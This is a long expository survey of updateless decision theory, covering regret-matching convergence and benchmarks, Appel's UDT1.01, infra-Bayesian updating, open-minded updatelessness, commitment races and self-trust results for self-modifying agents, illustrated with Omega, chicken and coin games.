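Until recently there was no proof that the method worked on problems of this kind. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) proved that regret matching+ reaches policies that come as close as desired to passing the causal test. The number of steps guaranteed to bring the error down to *ε* grew as 1/*ε*^4 if the tallies started high enough, and as 1/*ε*^8 if they started at zero, as they usually do. *Self-Bounding Regret Matching+ in Potential Games and Product-Simplex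 Optimization* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, preprint, August 2026) reduced this to 1/*ε*^2 when the agent updates its decision points in turn. Cutting the error to a tenth then multiplies the guaranteed number of steps by 100, instead of by 10,000 or more.

This improvement has limits. When there are several decision points and the tallies start at zero, the bound includes a factor that depends on the search's path and can be arbitrarily large. The general theorem also doesn't cover updating all the decision points at once, and it guarantees a stable policy, which may not be a good one.

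Tewolde and colleagues tested how good the policies are in practice with a 2026 benchmark of 61 problems, comparing regret matching with gradient ascent, AMSGrad (a more adaptive gradient method) and the exact solver Gurobi.

| Method | Matched the best value that any method found | Finished within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 36.1% | 27.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 44.3% | 72.1% |
| AMSGrad | 60.7% | 98.4% |
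| Regret matching | 70.5% | 83.6% |
| Regret matching+ | 70.5% | 90.2% |

A local method finishes when it reaches a policy that is stable to within one part in a million. The comparison favoured the gradient methods, because the experimenters tried 4 settings of gradient ascent and 27 of AMSGrad on each problem and reported the fastest. Even so, in a simulation problem with four million nodes, gradient ascent took 45 minutes to find a policy that regret matching+ found in 7.

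The local methods matched Gurobi's confirmed answers on the problems shown in the main text, but not on all the problems in the full results. In one randomly generated problem with about 7,000 nodes, the best policy is worth 0.53, but each local method reached a median of about 0.50 over 12 runs from random starting policies. In another with about 12,000 nodes, the best policy is worth 1.00, and the medians were between 0.90 and 0.97. These losses are modest, but they occurred on problems without special structure, and nothing in the local methods' output indicated that a better policy existed.

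The losses can be much larger in problems built to cause trouble. In the family of games that Tewolde and colleagues constructed for this purpose, the score for choosing one action with probability *x* is

(*x*^*k* − *ε*)^2 / *ε*.

If *ε* is 0.01 and *k* is 100, the score is about 98 at *x* = 1 and 0.01 at *x* = 0. But the score falls as *x* rises from 0 to about 0.955, so about 95 per cent of random starting points lead to *x* = 0.

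In other games regret matching fails because its first steps are too large. Suppose an agent chooses between left and right four times without remembering its earlier choices, and gets 16 points only if it goes left twice and then right twice. If it goes left with probability *x*, its expected score is 16 × *x*^2 × (1 − *x*)^2. The best policy is to go left half the time, which gives an expected score of 1. Gradient ascent finds this policy if it starts close enough to it. Unless regret matching starts exactly at one half, it jumps to always going left or always going right and stays there, because the score and its slope are both zero at those points.

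### Environments with separate effects

These methods assume that the agent can describe the whole game, which soon becomes impossible if the environment can respond to the entire policy. In *UDT1.01*, Appel (writing as Diffractor, 2024) looked for a restriction that would shorten the description while still allowing for predictors.

Appel's proposal is that each entry of the policy should have its own separate effect on what happens next. In a *locally affine* environment, the probability of observing *o* after history *h* is

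*P*(*o* | *h*, *π*) = Σ over *h*′ and *a* of *w*(*h*, *o*, *h*′, *a*) × *π*(*a* | *h*′).

Here *π*(*a* | *h*′) is the probability that the policy takes action *a* after history *h*′, and the weights *w* are fixed. Making the agent 10 percentage points more likely to pay after tails has the same effect on Omega's generosity after heads, whatever the rest of the policy is. Specifying the environment requires a weight for every pair of histories instead of a number for every policy.

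| Steps (two actions, two observations) | Numbers needed in general | Numbers needed if locally affine |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,792 | 196 |
| 5 | About 133 billion | 3,844 |
| 10 | About 1.8 × 10^311 | About 4.2 million |

The description still grows exponentially with the number of steps, but no longer double-exponentially. For ten steps it fits easily on an ordinary computer.

Appel argues that the restriction is less limiting than it seems, because an agent can use it as an approximation. If the environment responds smoothly to the policy, the agent can replace each curved response with its tangent at the current policy. The approximation is good for small changes and can be absurd for large ones. Suppose a guard is alert with probability *p*^2, where *p* is the agent's probability of breaking in, and the agent currently breaks in 60 per cent of the time. The tangent is 0.36 + 1.2 × (*p*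 − 0.6), which gives the guard a −36 per cent chance of being alert if the agent never breaks in. Appel therefore reserves the name *strong locally affine* for environments in which the formula gives valid probabilities for every policy.

If each entry also had a separate effect on expected utility, the agent could choose the best action at each decision point without considering the others. UDT1.0 would then be enough, and a single pass through the entries would find the best policy. However, separate effects on probabilities do not guarantee separate effects on expected utility, as Appel shows with the *Surprise Game*.

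In this game, an agent can accept a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with the same probability *p* that the agent fights. The policy is worth

0.5 × (1 − *p*) + *p* × (1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 0.5*p* − *p*^2.

Never fighting is worth 1/2 and always fighting is worth 0. The best policy is to fight one time in four, which is worth 9/16. The chance of a fight and the chance that the monster is prepared both depend linearly on *p*, but the agent's reward depends on their product. The coin game has the same structure if the agent first sees which sum it has chosen and then learns whether it gets the money. So a locally affine environment can still have several stable policies, some much worse than others.

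### Playing the action that the slope favours

An agent can look for a good local optimum by gradient ascent. It estimates its current policy, works out whether doing slightly more of each action would raise the prior score, adjusts the estimate a little, and repeats. In the Surprise Game the slope is 0.5 − 2*p*. If each adjustment is a tenth of the slope, an agent that starts at *p* = 0.6 moves to 0.53, then 0.474, closing a fifth of the remaining distance to the optimum at 0.25 each time.

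The other, cruder way is for the agent to calculate the slope once and take the action it favours. If the agent believes that it fights less than a quarter of the time, it fights, and if it believes that it fights more often than that, it takes the safe reward. A slope describes only small changes, and the agent is making the largest change possible, but Appel argues that the agent's beliefs about itself will correct for this apparent mistake.

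Suppose an agent plays many Surprise Games and takes *p* to be the share of past games in which it fought. It fights in the first game, and afterwards whenever *p* is at most one quarter. It then fights in games 1, 5, 9 and so on, which is the right frequency. But the pattern is easy to spot, and a monster that noticed the pattern would be prepared in exactly those games. The agent would then average 3/8, less than if it had never fought.

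A logical inductor should do better, because its traders would exploit the pattern too. If they confidently predicted that the agent would fight in game 5, the price of "the agent fights" would rise above 25 cents, and the agent would play safe. If they confidently predicted that it would play safe, the price would fall below 25 cents, and the agent would fight. The only stable price is one so close to 25 cents that the traders can't predict whether the agent's estimate will be above or below 25 cents. The agent then fights about a quarter of the time without random numbers. Demski made exploration unpredictable in the same way, using the sentence that refers to its own price.

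For that sentence, convergence to the threshold is a theorem. Appel only expects, and has not proved, that an agent following Appel's rule will settle near a local optimum, provided the inductor is working properly. It also matters who is doing the predicting, because a monster with more computing time than the traders might still predict the agent's next decision.

This kind of randomness also fails in the absent-minded driver problem. If the driver has the same beliefs at both exits, the rule gives him the same action at both, so he never gets home. Even if he continues on exactly two thirds of his trips, he averages only 2/3. To average 4/3, he needs a fresh random choice at each exit, such as a roll of a die.

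Self-correction also depends on the shape of the curve. With payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, the slope is negative when *p* is below 1/4 and positive when it is above. A driver who believes that he rarely continues will therefore leave, which confirms his belief, while one who believes that he often continues will continue. His initial belief determines whether he ends up always leaving, which is worth 1, or always continuing, which is worth 2.

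Appel hopes that such traps will matter less in large problems. The usual argument is that when there are thousands of directions, a point with zero slope is rarely a peak in all of them, so there is nearly always some way up. This argument is reasonable for policies that randomise everywhere. But a deterministic policy can instead be stable because every available change makes things worse, and adding decision points does not necessarily add a change that improves it.

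Twenty separate coin games, played together for the sum of their prizes, show how well an agent can expect to do. Each game has two stable pairs of choices, so there are 2^20 stable policies, or about a million, and only one of them is best. An agent that starts the entry-by-entry procedure from a random policy finds the best one about once in a million attempts. It almost always gets stuck at a worse policy, but it still earns an average of 300 dollars out of a possible 400 because it gets each game right half the time. If one large payment depended on getting all twenty games right, the agent would almost always miss it.

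### The claim for UDT1.01

So far the agent has chosen between actions. Appel then applied the same idea to algorithms for choosing actions, to handle observations the agent hadn't planned for. The policy has no entries for these individual observations, but it can have a general entry that specifies which algorithm to run on them.

In counterfactual mugging, for instance, the agent might calculate how much more often Omega rewards payers than refusers. Its entry for tails could be "pay", "refuse", or "pay if the calculated difference is more than one tenth". The last option lets the agent use the calculation without giving up the heads branch. A *metapolicy*, in Appel's terminology, is a rule that assigns a probability to each such algorithm after each history.

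The claimed result is that, for any metapolicy, history and rival algorithm, giving a little probability to the algorithm UDT1.01 at that history does at least as well as giving the same probability to the rival. Appel compares this to finding that the best way to improve any meal is to replace a little of it with salt, which would make a giant cube of salt the best meal. UDT1.01 is mostly the crude rule from the Surprise Game, which uses the unplanned information to estimate the slope and takes the action that estimate favours. It also includes some terms Appel had not expected, which concern dynamic consistency.

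The motive was a modest standard that Appel thinks any agent should meet. An agent should never do worse than it would have done by committing to a fixed action and ignoring its calculations, because then it would have reason to regret being able to think. The standard doesn't require the agent to find the best way of using its calculations.

The claim is weaker than the comparison with salt suggests. An algorithm can be the best small improvement to every metapolicy without being the best one to use throughout. UDT1.01 uses the agent's beliefs about its own policy, so its recommendation can change as the agent relies on it more. In the coin game, if the agent believes it would take 10 dollars on the other side, UDT1.01 leaves it as stuck as UDT1.0 does.

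The result also measures improvement by the agent's own beliefs. Appel's earlier posts include a fact about how the environment responds to each policy, but the setting for UDT1.01 has only the agent's opinions at each history about expected utilities, its own policy and the influence of its actions. If those opinions are wrong, an agent can follow the algorithm perfectly and still do badly.

Appel called the proof's assumptions "concerningly strong" and reported that plugging a logical inductor directly into the algorithm did not work. That failure is a serious gap, because the argument for the crude rule relied on an inductor to keep the agent's beliefs about itself accurate. Appel planned ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth. In December 2025 the series index still listed only the first five, all from 2024, and the fifth covers the difficulties with logical inductors.

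## When later knowledge may replace the policy

The methods so far all score policies by the agent's early beliefs. This secures the 45 dollars in Omega's game, but it also preserves any mistakes in those beliefs. An agent that updates on everything corrects its mistakes but then refuses Omega.

An agent with a fixed prior can still learn in ordinary ways, as Dai's urn game showed, but problems arise in three narrower cases. The prior may leave out a possibility, so that no policy entry allows for it. It may contain a baseless belief about what happens in other branches, which nothing in this branch can refute. Or the agent may have filled in an entry after very little thought. In each case a later self knows better, and the agent needs a rule for when to let that self decide.

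### The case for waiting

An agent that can earn 10 dollars by saying whether a digit of pi is odd or even does better to calculate the digit first than to fix its answer in advance. The same reasoning favours leaving decisions to a later self that will know more. Let *V*_now(*a*) be the utility an agent currently expects from action *a*, and *V*_later(*a*) the utility it will expect after more thought. Then

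E_now[max over *a* of *V*_later(*a*)] ≥ max over *a* of E_now[*V*_later(*a*)] = max over *a* of *V*_now(*a*).

The inequality holds because the later self rates its favourite action at least as highly as any action the agent could name now. The equality holds if the agent expects its later estimates to match its current ones on average. Appel argues that logical inductors satisfy this condition in the limit, and so come to favour thinking longer before they decide. The argument depends on assumptions that raise most of the philosophical questions.

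The most doubtful of these is that deciding on *a* now is worth no more than the value the agent expects its later self to assign to *a* if it waits. Appel gives two cases in which this is false. In one, a weak opponent can see commitments the agent makes now but can't work out what the agent will do later. In the game of chicken described earlier, an agent that visibly locks its steering wheel makes such an opponent swerve and gets 10. If the agent waits, the opponent sees no commitment and keeps going, so the later self can only choose between swerving for 0 and crashing for −100.

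In the other case, the agent can foresee that its later self will misjudge. Evaluated from the prior, an agent that updates on tails makes this mistake. Deciding before the toss to pay Omega is worth 45 dollars. If the agent waits and Omega foresees a refusal, the later self will value paying at −10 after tails, and the heads branch will yield nothing, for an average of −5. The argument for waiting therefore doesn't support refusing Omega, because it applies only when the earlier self has no specific reason to distrust the later one.

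### Whose beliefs to use

Appel's algorithm UDT1.01 applies this idea separately to each kind of effect an action can have.

| What the action affects | Whose beliefs UDT1.01 uses |
|---|---|
| The agent's future | The present self's |
| The past, such as whether a driver offered a lift | Those of the past self that the present decision affects |
| Other branches, such as what Omega does on heads | Those of the latest self that did not know which way things would go |

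For the past and for other branches, the rule picks the most recent self that could still commit the agent and had not yet seen how things turned out. A later self would treat the matter as settled, while an earlier one would rather wait and commit with better information. The agent can't consult its future self, and a self in another branch can't bind it. There may be no fact about what that self believes, for example if the digits of pi are different in its branch.

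When Omega uses a digit of pi, the rule selects the agent's most recent past self that had not yet calculated the digit. Demski's method chose one early stage, *f*(*n*), for the whole policy, whereas UDT1.01 can combine an hour-old belief about the digit with a belief formed in the last minute about the agent's finances. The terms Appel had not expected correct for cases where the past self thought the later self would overlook the special power of early commitments.

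Under this rule, the agent weighs these effects against each other, so it can break a commitment. Suppose that after tails the agent discovers that its last 10 dollars would buy medicine worth 150 dollars to it. By the earlier self's probabilities, paying Omega still gains ½ × 100 = 50 dollars through the heads branch, but it now costs ½ × 150 = 75 dollars, so the agent keeps the money. Appel compares this to a promise made with one life at stake, which need not be kept when the whole world is at stake, unless it can easily be kept as well.

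This is an attractive answer to how long to stay ignorant, but so far it is mostly informal. Appel left the assumptions behind it to a later post, which has not appeared. The rule also needs a clear moment at which the agent finds something out. Some calculations shift a probability gradually, so no particular self is the last one that did not know.

### Outgrowing early mistakes

If an agent keeps consulting its past selves, a foolish early belief might determine its actions forever. Appel's *influence measures* can be used to tell when this happens. They are simplest when there are two actions and two observations and the environment is locally affine, meaning that each policy entry has its own separate effect on what the agent observes. In that case, the influence of history *h*′ on history *h*, written *m*_*h*(*h*′), is how much switching the action at *h*′ changes the probability of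 the next observation at *h*, regardless of direction. An influence of 0.03 means a change of three percentage points.

Appel's rough test compares how much a decision influences the start of the agent's life with the probability μ(*h*′) that the agent ever faces that decision. Suppose an agent starts out believing that a patron is 3 percentage points more likely to fund it if it would bow to a certain statue. The funding is worth 100 dollars, and bowing means missing a chance to earn 100 dollars.

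| Probability of meeting the statue | Gain from the patron | Cost of bowing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 20 | Don't bow |
| 1% | 3 | 1 | Bow |

With equal stakes, the early belief wins only where the influence exceeds the probability. Let *h*_*i* be the first *i* observations of an endless history. The agent outgrows its early commitments if

(1/*n*) × Σ_*i* *m*_*h*(*h*_*i*) / μ(*h*_*i*) → 0 as *n* grows,

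for every early history *h*. The agent defers only when the ratio is above 1, so the share of decisions in which it defers can't be larger than this average.

In a strong locally affine environment, the formula gives valid probabilities for every policy, which limits how often the agent defers to any one early event. One policy makes the event as likely as possible by choosing the favourable action everywhere, and another makes it as unlikely as possible. The difference between these two probabilities is the total influence of all decisions on the event, so that influence is at most 1. The probabilities of the situations in which the agent defers therefore add up to less than 1, so the agent expects to defer to that event less than once in its whole life.

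That is an average, and an unlucky agent can do much worse. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure that each toss of a coin will land heads, and it lands tails every time. After ten tosses the agent is in a situation to which it gave a probability of 10^−20. If the influence of its decisions only halves at each step, that influence is still about 0.001 after ten tosses, which is far larger than 10^−20, so the agent continues to act on its old belief.

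The environment described earlier, in which only one policy does well, is outside this class and far more demanding. With ten steps, changing any of that policy's 1,023 entries loses the reward for certain, so each entry has an influence of 1 and the total is 1,023. An agent with enough faith in this environment never stops acting on that faith, because no observation can show that the punishment isn't happening in another branch. Appel's condition excludes such cases by assumption, much as theories of learning often assume that no single mistake is fatal. The actual world may or may not satisfy the condition.

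### An update that remembers other branches

An agent can also update without losing dynamic consistency by using *infra-Bayesianism*. Vanessa Kosoy developed this theory with Appel for agents that can't settle on one probability distribution. The agent considers a set of environments and judges each policy by its expected utility in the worst of them.

An ordinary update on history *h* keeps only what can happen from *h* onwards. Kosoy and Appel's update keeps two further numbers for each environment: λ, the probability of reaching *h*, and *b*, the contribution to expected utility from all the branches where *h* does not happen. A policy's score in that environment is then

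λ × (expected utility from *h* onwards) + *b*.

This is the prior score split into two parts, so the later self ranks policies exactly as the earlier one did. To calculate λ and *b*, the agent has to know what its policy does in cases where *h* never happens, but not what it does after *h*.

The environments in these sets respond only to what the agent actually does, so it isn't obvious how they can include Omega, who responds to what the agent would do. One encoding uses two environments, one where Omega has already predicted "pay" and one where it has predicted "refuse". This is not enough by itself, because the worst case can be an environment where the prediction is false. The usual remedy, the *Nirvana trick*, gives the agent an enormous reward whenever it contradicts the prediction, so such an environment is never the worst case.

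| Encoding and policy | Omega predicted "pay" | Omega predicted "refuse" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trick: pay | 45 | −5 | −5 |
| Without the trick: refuse | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| With the trick: pay | 45 | Enormous | 45 |
| With the trick: refuse | Enormous | 0 | 0 |

After tails, λ is one half in both environments, while *b* is 50 if Omega predicted "pay" and 0 if it predicted "refuse". With the trick, paying scores ½ × (−10) + 50 = 45 and refusing scores 0, as they did before the toss. The update preserves whatever ranking the encoding produced, so without the trick the agent consistently refuses, both before and after the toss, and misses the expected gain of 45 dollars.

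If the designer instead used a single environment in which Omega reads the policy, *b* would be 50 for an agent that pays and 0 for one that refuses. The value of *b* would depend on the choice the agent is making, so the agent couldn't calculate it beforehand.

An agent can safely behave as if it had updated in the ordinary way if its choice at *h* changes neither λ nor *b*, because the two numbers then have no effect on the ranking. Demski and colleagues state nearly the same condition for updateless decision theory and illustrate it with a variant of Omega's game. In this variant, the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent watches some practice tosses before the one that counts.

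If ten practice tosses all land tails, the probability of tails on the next toss is 11/12. Whether the agent should then pay depends on how Omega treats the practice tosses. If Omega rewards the agent on heads for what it would have done after seeing these same tosses, paying is worth 100 × 1/12 − 10 × 11/12, a loss of about 83 cents. The agent should refuse, as it should whenever the probability of tails exceeds 10/11. But Omega might instead set the chance of a reward on heads equal to the overall probability that the agent pays, averaged over all the practice tosses it might have seen. Paying after any given sequence then gains 50 dollars on heads and costs at most 10 on tails, both multiplied by the probability of that sequence, so the agent should pay whatever the results of the practice tosses.

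So the agent should use the evidence exactly when Omega uses it to make the prediction. This rule is better than any general preference for early or late beliefs, but it requires the agent to know how Omega makes predictions.

Keeping only λ and *b* also means an early self has to know less. Someone may believe that refusing to reveal secrets serves her well on the whole without being able to list the situations in which it helps. Appel calls expected utility a *complexity shield* for this reason. For ten steps with two actions and two observations, describing a locally affine environment takes about 4.2 million numbers, while recording only how each future decision affects current expected utility takes a few thousand. This smaller count still grows exponentially with the number of steps. Grouping similar situations could reduce it much further, but Appel did not know a principled way to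 do this.

### Possibilities the prior left out

All these rules assume that the earlier self had an opinion about whatever the agent later learns. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers an agent that discovers a possibility it had never thought of. A *closed-minded* agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan. An *open-minded* agent asks what prior it should have had at the outset if it had thought of the possibility then. It then switches to the policy that is best by that prior, among those consistent with what it has already done.

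In one example, Alice plays chicken against a predictor who moves first. A normal predictor foresees Alice's policy and dares only if she would swerve in response. Alice gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she dares, −1 if she swerves after the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare and crash. At first she knows of only normal predictors, so she plans always to dare. When the predictor dares anyway, it occurs to her that some predictors might be crazy and dare no matter what.

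| Alice's policy if the predictor dares | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Score if 20% are crazy | Score if 5% are crazy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If Alice's revised prior gives crazy predictors more than one chance in ten, she should swerve. But a normal predictor can foresee this and dare in order to make her consider crazy predictors and swerve. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0.

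Macé and colleagues show that an open-minded agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that is best by its revised prior. They define a version that refuses to reconsider whenever reconsidering would let someone exploit it, but they prefer the version that accepts some exploitation. That choice is hard to fault given the revised prior. At 20 per cent, swerving leaves Alice 1 worse off against normal predictors and 9 better off against crazy ones.

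An open-minded agent might still want to make itself closed-minded. Macé and colleagues list three possible reasons: open-mindedness takes more computation, it might lead to beliefs or preferences the agent doesn't now endorse, and other agents may find a closed-minded policy easier to predict and so respond to it better.

The proposal depends on distinguishing new concepts, which may change the prior, from ordinary evidence, which must not. The 5 per cent column shows why this distinction matters. With that prior, Alice's best policy is to dare. A normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so a predictor that dares must be crazy. An agent that updated would swerve, but Alice must dare and crash, because the policy was worth the risk from the outset. If she lets what she has just seen push her prior from 5 to 20 per cent, she swerves. But she has to choose that number while looking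 at a predictor that has just dared, and seeing it dare is what gave her the idea.

She could try to keep the two apart with a rule for revising priors. Under a popular one, *reverse Bayesianism*, new concepts should leave the ratios between old probabilities unchanged. Macé and colleagues cite arguments by Mahtani and by Steele and Stefánsson that this can't hold in general, because becoming aware of something can itself bear on the old comparison. Someone who thinks heads and tails equally likely may reasonably change her mind when she first learns that some coins are weighted towards heads.

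Alice could also have reserved some probability for "something I haven't thought of". According to a reply in the discussion under *Open-minded updatelessness*, this would reduce the risk of bad commitments. But once the vague possibility became a specific one, Alice would still have to decide whether to judge her policy by her old prior or her new one.

The distinction is usable in clear cases, such as learning a rule of a board game midway versus seeing the dice. But a calculation often provides a concept and evidence together, and Macé and colleagues leave mathematical uncertainty for later work. The term has since widened, and LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited by Demski in May 2026, applies it to any approach that allows some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

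### Beliefs that observation can't correct

Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024) argues for a wider revision of this kind. Suppose the agent's prior gives 1 per cent to Lizard World, whose inhabitants admire updating and will pay 10,000 dollars to any agent that would refuse to pay Omega on Earth. Refusing is then worth 100 dollars under the prior, and paying Omega is worth 0.99 × 45, or about 44.55. The agent refuses however much evidence it gathers that it lives on Earth, because it still scores policies with Lizard World at 1 per cent. An agent needs a broad prior to learn, and a broad prior contains many such worlds.

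Commenters on the LessWrong post *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* doubted that the problem is this serious. One pointed out that the lizards have influence only if they outweigh anti-lizards who reward the opposite behaviour. Demski conceded that he had overstated the point but thought exact cancellation unlikely. Another commenter noted that an ordinary Bayesian can also have a strange prior, for example that a god will reward people after death for never eating apples. Demski replied that the updateless version is harder to deal with.

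His possible remedy, *Eventual Learning*, lets the agent update with a delay. At time *t* it applies updateless decision theory to the beliefs it would have after updating on everything up to time *g*(*t*), where *g*(*t*) grows without limit. Suppose the delay is one year and Omega comes every week. If Omega tosses a new coin each time, every result is less than a year old when the agent answers, so the agent always pays. If Omega keeps returning because of a single toss that landed tails, the agent pays for a year and then stops. It also stops taking the lizards into account once it has been on Earth long enough.

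The delay does not remove the inconsistency. Before the single toss, each later week of paying is worth 45 dollars on average, so the agent would want to bind itself to pay for longer than a year. Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that updateless agents can fail to learn in a way that looks bad, but he does not claim that it is a true requirement of rationality. Readers disagreed about whether the failure looks bad, and several were content to pay every week. The lizard example is a better illustration, because the agent there gives up money for the sake of a world that few people would take seriously.

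Demski's deeper argument is that people who are unsure which prior they endorse should update on that question. Suppose, by analogy, that the builders of an AI system want it to use their own prior but have narrowed that prior down to two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster. They would want the system to find out which candidate is right and discard the other.

A commenter answered that an ordinary updateless agent can already handle this kind of uncertainty. Demski replied with an example in which an agent gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that rainbows are valuable and that puppies are, and will observe which is true. Making rainbows is worth 100 under the first hypothesis, and making puppies is worth 90 under the second. In the last column, each hypothesis is a *nosy neighbour*, meaning that its values apply equally to what the agent makes in the world where the other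 hypothesis is true.

| Policy | Ordinary hypotheses | Nosy neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Make whichever turns out to be valuable | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whichever turns out to be worthless | 0 | 95 |

With ordinary hypotheses, the best policy is to learn. But if the prior contains nosy neighbours, the agent makes rainbows even after finding out that only puppies matter, because what happens here still matters under the discarded hypothesis. A sensible prior might not contain nosy neighbours, and Demski agreed that they may be nonsense, but he thinks it is hard to exclude nonsense from a broad prior without learning.

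### Learning against commitment

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that no design avoids the choice between learning and commitment. Each fact an agent uses in its decisions helps it respond to its situation, but also weakens its coordination with versions of itself in other situations and gives other agents a way to manipulate it. The agent can't avoid this by learning everything first and then deciding what to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned. There are exceptions when the agent knows what it will face, though usually it doesn't. For example, if it needs a digit of pi only to answer a quiz show host, it can plan to calculate the digit then and forget it afterwards.

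The conflict is sharpest between agents that respond to one another. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options arose. Someone who commits first can exploit such an agent, because it will choose the best option left to it. All such agents therefore want to commit first, as in the race Demski described.

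An agent that commits early is betting that its prior is right. In a game of chicken with payoffs of 10, 0 and −100, committing to keep going has an expected payoff of 10 × *q* − 100 × (1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability that the other driver will give way. This is positive if *q* is above 10/11. If two agents each put *q* at 95 per cent, both expect to gain 4.50, so both commit and both get −100. Soto suggests that agents that update may last longer in such a world, though they might also lose most of their resources to exploitation.

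Yudkowsky objected in the comments that a properly updateless agent never has to avoid information. Such an agent learns by responding to news as its past self would have wanted, so information can't harm it unless someone punishes it merely for knowing something. Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn, but worried that agents with different priors will disagree about which facts should affect which actions, and may then clash.

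The two accounts partly concern different agents. Yudkowsky's claim holds for an agent whose policy already covers the new information. A bounded agent that has never considered the game of Chicken can't just look up its earlier instructions. It may have to think about its opponent to work out what its past self would have wanted, and that thinking may reveal what the opponent will do.

Another commenter described an updateless procedure for a real computer that is nearly the same as the search loop. The agent keeps improving its policy and always acts on the best one found so far. The commenter expected this agent to do at least as well as one that always updates, because it could adopt an updating policy wherever that scored best. Earlier in the same exchange, while discussing how agents might coordinate by reasoning about each other, Soto had warned that an agent's early beliefs may give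 it reason not to think more about what others will do. The search has the same problem whenever a policy's score depends on other agents.

The same commenter proposed a way to discourage early commitments. In chicken, two agents could toss a coin to decide who swerves, for an average of 5 each. If one has committed to keep going instead, the other also keeps going with probability *r*. The committed driver then averages 10 × (1 − *r*) − 100 × *r*, which is below 5 when *r* is above 1/22, so a 5 per cent chance of a crash is enough to make committing worse than tossing the coin. At that probability, the other driver loses an average of 5 by carrying out the threat, but if the threat prevents the commitment, it never has to carry it out.

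Soto asked why an agent should risk a crash after learning that the other driver won't swerve, which is the same question as why an agent should pay Omega. He also pointed out that the other driver might have a different idea of fairness and punish the agent. The calculation works when both agents accept the coin toss, but it doesn't get them to accept it.

Nobody has yet found a general solution. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) initially argued that a superintelligent AI could resist such pressure by not simulating its opponent until it had committed itself. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and then claimed only that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between commitments from escalating into disaster. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes how agents that can make credible commitments could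 agree to cooperate only with others bound by the same rule, but could also lock in incompatible demands.

### Following a smaller shared rule

According to a series of LessWrong comments, an agent has to choose how much to forget. It loses its coordination with other versions of itself if it forgets too little, and can't calculate anything useful if it forgets too much. An agent that ignores part of what it knows is in effect letting a different, more ignorant agent decide. The proposal is to choose that agent deliberately. It would be a small program, called the *updateless core*, shared by all the versions of the agent that follow it.

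The core can be as limited as a promise, a law or a moral principle. It governs one aspect of behaviour, and the agent decides everything else using all it knows. The core might be "accept a predictor's offer if the gain, weighted by the odds of a fair draw, exceeds the cost". Versions of the agent that see heads, see tails or have calculated the digit of pi can all follow this rule without needing a complete policy.

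The agent should adopt the core because of what kind of rule it is, before looking at what it recommends in the present case. If the agent checked the recommendation first, it would follow the rule on heads and drop it on tails. Adopting a rule may itself be a response to new information, so the agent can still learn when it adopts one. Separate agents could also share such a rule as a kind of contract, without simulating each other in detail.

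One participant doubted that this would help, because a small program made by a large, complicated agent might be as hard to judge as its maker. The reply was that a small program recommends the same thing whoever runs it, as 23 + 17 is 40 whoever does the addition. That explains how both parties can know what the contract recommends. The participant then asked how anyone could know that the large agent would follow it. The answer was that each party only has to follow the contract, and the contract has to reason about the whole class of agents that might follow it. The participant found this answer too abstract, and it doesn't show that any particular agent will follow the contract.

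A small core doesn't prevent bad choices either, since an agent can adopt a bad rule early. A comment under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* suggests a partial safeguard: an agent could make many local commitments, each coordinating a group of closely related versions of itself. These groups could later coordinate with one another as they grow more capable. By this standard, a commitment that rules out any further coordination is bad.

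### When an earlier self can trust a later one

An agent that can edit itself needs a reason to leave its later self alone. Demski and colleagues say that one decision-maker *trusts* another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. Their 2025 paper sketches three results, all of which assume a fair environment. Roughly, this means that modifying oneself to act in some way has the same consequences as acting that way without the modification.

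The proof that a UDT1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself takes a few lines. Any policy that includes self-modification has the same outward behaviour as some policy without it, so by fairness the two are worth the same. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation chooses the whole policy, so no self has to trust another. They want a result that satisfies the *Vingean principle*, under which trust should not require the earlier self to predict exactly what the later one will do.

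UDT1.0 comes closer because it chooses one action at a time. But an agent using it can get stuck taking 10 dollars on both sides in the coin game, and would then want to change itself. The second result rules this out by assuming that if another policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent also rates each of that policy's actions at least as highly as its own action.

In the third result, the agent reasons about its own decision procedure. It knows that its later self will follow UDT1.0, but not which action this will produce. In exchange, the proof needs several other assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one policy entry and may not trigger further modifications. The agent must also expect that leaving a choice to its later self's maximisation will turn out at least as well as the best specific choice it can evaluate now, which is a strong assumption for a bounded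 agent. Demski and colleagues compare this expectation to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

The fairness assumption is also open to challenge. A commenter on Demski's 2024 post argued that an earlier and a later decision can be correlated with different things. For example, a person programming an AI system reasons much like other people, while the system a thousand years later may reason much like other superintelligent systems. The programmer might not want the system to act on correlations that apply to its choice but not to the programmer's. Demski thought a proof could reasonably assume that there are no such differences. The commenter agreed that this would answer the objection, but would not rely on the assumption in practice.

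None of the three theorems covers an agent whose beliefs change as it calculates. The paper suggests treating the agent's complete set of beliefs at each moment as its observation, so that a policy assigns actions to belief states. A logical inductor can't do this directly, because at any moment it has prices for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those prices would be longer than any sentence it has priced. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that extends its beliefs consistently to such long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that, with a few further constraints, this would allow a version of UDT1.0 that trusts its later selves while it is still calculating.
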